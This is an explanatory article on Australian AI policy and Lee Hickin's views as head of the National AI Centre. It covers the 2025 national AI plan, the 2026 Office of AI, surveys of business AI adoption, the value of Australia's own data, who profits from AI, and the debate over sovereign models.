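The government had still not announced a decision when Hickin launched the AI6. He said at a Brisbane event in October 2025 that the practices would give leaders clarity, while lawyers and academics there wanted certainty about the government's approach, according to The Qldr's *AI guidance refresh as industry awaits national plan* (2025).

In the National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, the Australian government decided against a separate AI Act and mandatory guardrails, according to a briefing by the law firm MinterEllison, *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. It would rely instead on existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and work. Ministers set aside A$29.9 million for the AI Safety Institute, according to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025). The Productivity Commission's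 final report, released later that month, still recommended AI-specific law only as a last resort.

Greens senator David Shoebridge dismissed the plan as "glib assurances" in Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*. The government also dropped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) report in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that Toby Walsh, a leading Australian AI researcher, then warned that the lack of guardrails put young people at risk of being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech".

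The government had already abandoned the most important rules under discussion when Hickin told Place that the centre had dwelt too much on "risks and rules". His shift in emphasis closely matched official policy. That policy also made the centre's voluntary guidance more important, because there would be no AI-specific law.

Policy shifted again two months after the interview, when the government set up an Office of AI on 15 July 2026 to coordinate the design of new AI legislation, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said they expected to legislate a set of Australian Standards for AI early in 2027. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. AI companies would not be allowed to train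 models on Australian creative work without the artist's control.

Kuang (2026), writing for the broadcaster SBS, called this a shift towards tougher regulation and noted pressure for more action on AI's risks. The announced standards deal mainly with data centres, training and copyright rather than a bank's loan decisions or an employer's screening software, so they are not a return to the 2024 proposal. The ministers promised to set out consumer safety priorities separately. Lisa Given, an information scientist quoted in RMIT University's *Why Australia's new office marks a turning point for AI governance* (2026), said the government was also reviving a digital duty of care, which would hold technology companies to account for harmful content and design.

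The AI6 may still acquire some legal force. According to Dundas Lawyers' *Artificial intelligence law*, the new standards will build on the centre's guidance, which stays voluntary unless a law, a regulation or a contract incorporates it. A large company could therefore make the six practices binding on a small supplier by contract. Hickin does not appear to have commented publicly on the Office of AI or the planned law.

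## Why does he want wider AI adoption, and where does he see Australia's advantage?

Hickin wants Australia to become "a world-leading AI adopting nation", as he put it when he launched ai.gov.au. He expects wider use of AI to bring economic opportunity and business growth, and wants charities, social enterprises and First Nations businesses to share in them. In three interviews as head of the National AI Centre, he discussed what holds organisations back from adopting AI and where Australia could do best.

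### Why organisations only dabble

In February 2026, Hickin appeared on The AI Grapple podcast in an episode titled *Australia's AI Strategy Explained by the Head of the National AI Centre*. One theme, according to the host's summary, was why many organisations get stuck in an "AI dabble" phase. Staff at such a firm might try a chatbot and find it useful, but nothing else about the business changes. The notes suggest that being clear about the business problem helps them get past it. A bakery that wants to throw away less bread, rather than just "use AI", knows what data it needs and can measure whether a forecasting tool has helped.

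The episode also distinguished between using AI, transforming with it and building with it. An accounting firm uses AI when its staff draft letters with a chatbot. It transforms with AI when it redesigns its month-end work around software that matches invoices to payments, and builds with AI when it develops its own AI tool to sell. The distinction helps a firm work out how much money and expertise it needs. Drafting letters with a chatbot, for example, doesn't require an engineer.

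Another theme was that most AI failures are human rather than technical. Whether that is true depends on how one classifies the failures. If a tool that summarises contracts leaves out a penalty clause, and nobody compares the summary with the contract, both the software and the staff have failed. Treating the failure as human is useful for managers, who can improve the checking but can't repair the model, but it would be a mistake for the supplier.

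A business can't outsource responsibility to vendors or government, according to The AI Grapple's notes. It has to answer for its decision to rely on the summaries, even if, like Hickin's farmer, it can't inspect the model. The notes also say AI amplifies poor data practices. For example, if a company has never restricted who can open its salary files, an AI assistant that searches every shared folder will make them much easier to find.

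Hickin also discussed AI adoption on DBrief, a podcast from the Australian Industry Group, an employers' association. According to the undated show notes, Australia is a strong adopter of AI tools, but many businesses use them in "relatively shallow ways". A lack of confidence, trust or leadership is often a bigger barrier than access to the technology. The businesses that make progress tend to have strong leaders, staff who understand AI, and a clear purpose for using it.

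The notes also recommend judging agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) by business outcomes rather than hype. That is a good way to decide what to buy, but it can miss harm to other people. An agent that wrongly cancels a small supplier's orders could still save its owner money.

### How many businesses use AI?

Estimates of how many Australian businesses use AI differ widely. The official figure is 12%, from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2026). Hickin's own centre put the share of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) using AI at 43% in *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026). The bank NAB found a similar share among SMEs in *Beyond the Hype* (2026).

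| Source | Period | Who answered | What counted as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Bureau of Statistics | Year to June 2025 | Random sample of about 7,000 businesses with employees | Selecting AI from a list of technologies in use | 12% |
| Saadeldin | December 2025 to February 2026 | At least 400 SMEs a month, from research panels | "Some level" of adoption | 43% |
| NAB | Published August 2026 | SMEs | Actively using AI | About 40% |

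The rapid growth in AI use doesn't explain the gap between the first two figures. MLex's *AI adoption by SMEs reveals 'positive trend,' Australian government says* (2025) reports that adoption in the centre's survey was already 40% in the last quarter of 2024, and that quarter falls within the bureau's survey year.

The surveys' design is a likelier explanation. The National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption* defines AI broadly, as technology that lets machines simulate intelligent behaviour, and firms can answer that they are still implementing it. People who join online research panels may also be more comfortable with technology than other business owners.

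The Australian Bureau of Statistics drew a random sample and got replies from 87.9% of it, according to its *Characteristics of Australian Business methodology* (2026), so its sample is the more reliable. But an owner ticking a list could easily forget the AI built into ordinary software, or not know that staff use ChatGPT, so the true share for that year was probably above 12%.

International figures don't clearly support the description of Australia as a strong adopter. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*, 35% of businesses with 200 or more staff reported using AI, against about 11% of small and micro businesses. About 37% of US firms with at least 250 employees were using it by early May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Singapore's labour ministry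 found that 28.5% of firms had adopted AI in early 2026, according to Marketing-Interactive's *AI adoption still stuck at the starting line for most firms*, though the ministry's sample averaged about 190 workers per workplace.

AI adoption among large firms looks roughly equal in Australia and the United States, allowing for the older Australian data. Hickin may have been thinking of individuals rather than firms, since The AI Grapple's notes mention per-capita adoption and say that global rankings can give a distorted picture of Australia.

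There is better evidence that much of the use is shallow. In *Building AI capability through collaboration*, Hickin (2026) cited NAB's finding that one in five SMEs using AI reported transformational improvements, and NAB's score of 3.8 out of 10 for workforce readiness. NAB's *Unlocking AI Potential* (2026) gives the first figure on its cover as one in five SMEs, rather than one in five of those using AI. If about 40% of SMEs use AI, Hickin's version would mean that about 8% of all SMEs had seen such improvements.

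Saadeldin found signs that use is deepening. Broad use across a business reached its highest level in seven months, while limited use declined. But the overall share has risen only from 40% to 43% since late 2024, and with samples of this size that could be chance.

The centre's survey also supports Hickin's view that trust is the main barrier. Around 65% of the businesses that weren't adopting AI either distrusted its decisions or strongly preferred to keep people in control, and 54% thought it was irrelevant to them. Saadeldin attributes much of this perceived irrelevance to a lack of examples from similar businesses. But some owners, such as a hairdresser with a full appointment book, may be right that they have little to gain from AI, and someone who wants a person to make the decisions doesn't necessarily lack confidence or knowledge.

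More confidence is not always an improvement, either. Only about half of the SMEs using AI check its output before it affects customers, and fewer tell customers they use AI or give them a formal way to raise concerns. If the centre persuades more firms to use AI without persuading them to check its output, more customers will be exposed to its mistakes.

### Australia's own data

In SmartCompany's *Lee Hickin on Why Australia’s AI Edge Isn’t What You Think* (2026), Hickin says Australia should look for "data and insights and knowledge that is unique to us", and names agriculture, biochemistry and medicine, and resources and mining. He argues that Australia already leads the world in some of these industries, and wants them to produce insights they can sell globally. The DBrief notes likewise say that Australia's biggest AI opportunity is "not building the next ChatGPT".

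The SmartCompany journalist added their own reasons. Miners hold decades of geological surveys, farms generate data on soil and crop yields, and medical institutes manage large clinical datasets. As general-purpose models become widely available, more of the value may come from products that combine them with data competitors don't have. For instance, a mining company could use its old drilling records to train a model that suggests where to drill next. A rival with the same general-purpose model but no such records would struggle to match it.

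That advantage depends on data that companies can use. The Perth USAsia Centre, a foreign-policy institute, describes Australia's data as rich but fragmented across old systems, and suggests sorting and cleaning it to form a national collection. The journalist noted that large established companies often hold the most valuable data, so startups may not be able to get it. Patients may also not have agreed to the use of their medical data in a commercial product.

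Many businesses make little use of the data they have. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, only 10% actively collected or analysed data to make decisions in 2024–25, down from 24% three years earlier, although a redesign of the survey may account for some of the fall. Agriculture, the first industry Hickin named, is one of the slowest to take up AI. Saadeldin reported that fewer than 30% of agricultural SMEs had adopted it, compared with more than half in health and education.

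Agriculture's slow start doesn't rule the sector out, because it leaves more room for improvement. But Hickin's advice to industry was "here's the data you understand, do something amazing with it", and many farms would need help with the data first.

### Who would keep the profits?

The journalist raised the question of who would profit. If foreign companies own the models and the platforms that deliver them, they could take much of the value that AI adds to Australian industries. The article quotes Hickin on creating value but not on who would keep it.

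Charlton's August 2026 lecture, *ANU Crawford School of Public Policy Annual Lecture*, centred on that question. He called adoption "only half the story" and said the other half was ownership. When every firm in an industry uses the same technology, competition forces them to pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices. The lasting profits go to whoever owns the scarce assets, such as chips, models and intellectual property. Australia's output could therefore rise a lot while its national income rose less.

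Charlton estimated that Australians already spend A$5–8 billion a year on AI, most of which goes overseas. He said that when a customer pays a leading AI company a dollar, about five cents goes to electricity and ten cents to the data centre's buildings, cooling and power equipment. Another 35–45 cents goes to computing equipment, and the rest covers software, research, staff and returns to investors. A country that supplied only the power and the buildings would compete for about 15 cents of each dollar.

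These are rough estimates, as Charlton acknowledged, and there are no official statistics on AI imports. He said spending was doubling every year and could reach A$20–40 billion within a decade. If it kept doubling, it would pass A$20 billion in about two years, so his forecast assumes growth will slow sharply.

A large import bill isn't a loss in itself. Charlton accepted that a business that spends a dollar on AI and gains more than a dollar leaves the country better off, and when the customers are Australian, lower prices benefit Australians too. His argument is stronger for exports such as iron ore, because if AI makes mining cheaper everywhere, overseas buyers will get much of the benefit.

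Hickin's emphasis on unique data partly addresses Charlton's concern, because data that rivals can't copy is one of the scarce assets that earn lasting profits. Charlton also wanted Australia to keep the value of its agricultural and resources data, and to apply AI across its industries. But Charlton went further than Hickin has in public by calling for Australian customers to buy Australian AI and for large cloud companies to give local startups access to computing power.

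The difference may come from their jobs. Hickin's National AI Centre works mainly on adoption, and it lists support for adoption and domestic capability under separate goals of the National AI Plan.

### Does Australia need its own models?

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to control, or secure access to, the models, computing power and data it depends on. A country that relies on foreign models could lose them if a supplier or the supplier's government cut off access.

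In October 2026, local technology companies and AI experts told a parliamentary committee that Australia should build AI capability "from the ground up" instead of relying solely on American companies training their models there. Hendry (2026) reports in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* that they wanted the government to buy from local firms, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. These agreements often limit how far a government can favour domestic suppliers. Hendry calls the committee a Senate committee, but it was probably the joint committee on AI, whose October hearings Brookes (2026) covered in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*.

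Sue Keay, director of the UNSW AI Institute, had made a similar case in NSSN's *Australia at the AI crossroads*. She called it dangerous to say that Australia is too small or too late, or should buy AI "off the shelf", and pointed to Australian successes such as Wi-Fi and the cochlear implant. Those inventions support her claim that a small country can invent important technology, but neither required a country to keep spending billions on computing power to stay competitive.

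Cost is the main argument against a home-grown frontier model. The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia’s chance to shape AI’s future* (2026) calls the plan's decision not to pursue one wise, because such a model would cost billions and fall behind within months. It recommends instead that Australia attract foreign AI companies to build data centres and do research there, which it says would give the country more influence over them. The government has since taken up part of this idea, and by September it was pressing American companies to train frontier models in Australia, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026). The Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that middle powers do best when they become indispensable in a few chosen areas.

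Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a middle option between building a model and renting one. Charlton said the strongest were nearly as capable as frontier models at roughly a third of the price, and that a mid-sized organisation could train one on its own data to beat a frontier system at a narrow task. A mining company that ran such a model on its own computers would pay no usage fees to a foreign AI company, and no supplier could withdraw the model. The company would still depend on foreign chips, but this is a practical way to do what Hickin recommends.

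Hickin's position is closest to the Lowy Institute's. The AI Grapple's notes describe sovereignty as "ecosystems, not isolation" and emphasise a strong domestic AI industry that can also benefit from foreign investment. He therefore shares the local companies' wish for Australian suppliers, but there is no public record of him supporting preferential procurement. He disagrees with them if building "from the ground up" means training a competitor to ChatGPT.

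The joint committee has since recommended a mixture of these approaches. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee's November report supports building data centres and training frontier AI models in Australia. The committee also wants conditions on the companies that do the training and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* reported that several technology executives called the recommendations a solid start if the government acts on them. Reserved capacity could especially help the sort of company Hickin has in mind, such as a startup that wants to train a crop-disease model on Australian farm data but can't outbid an American AI company for chips.
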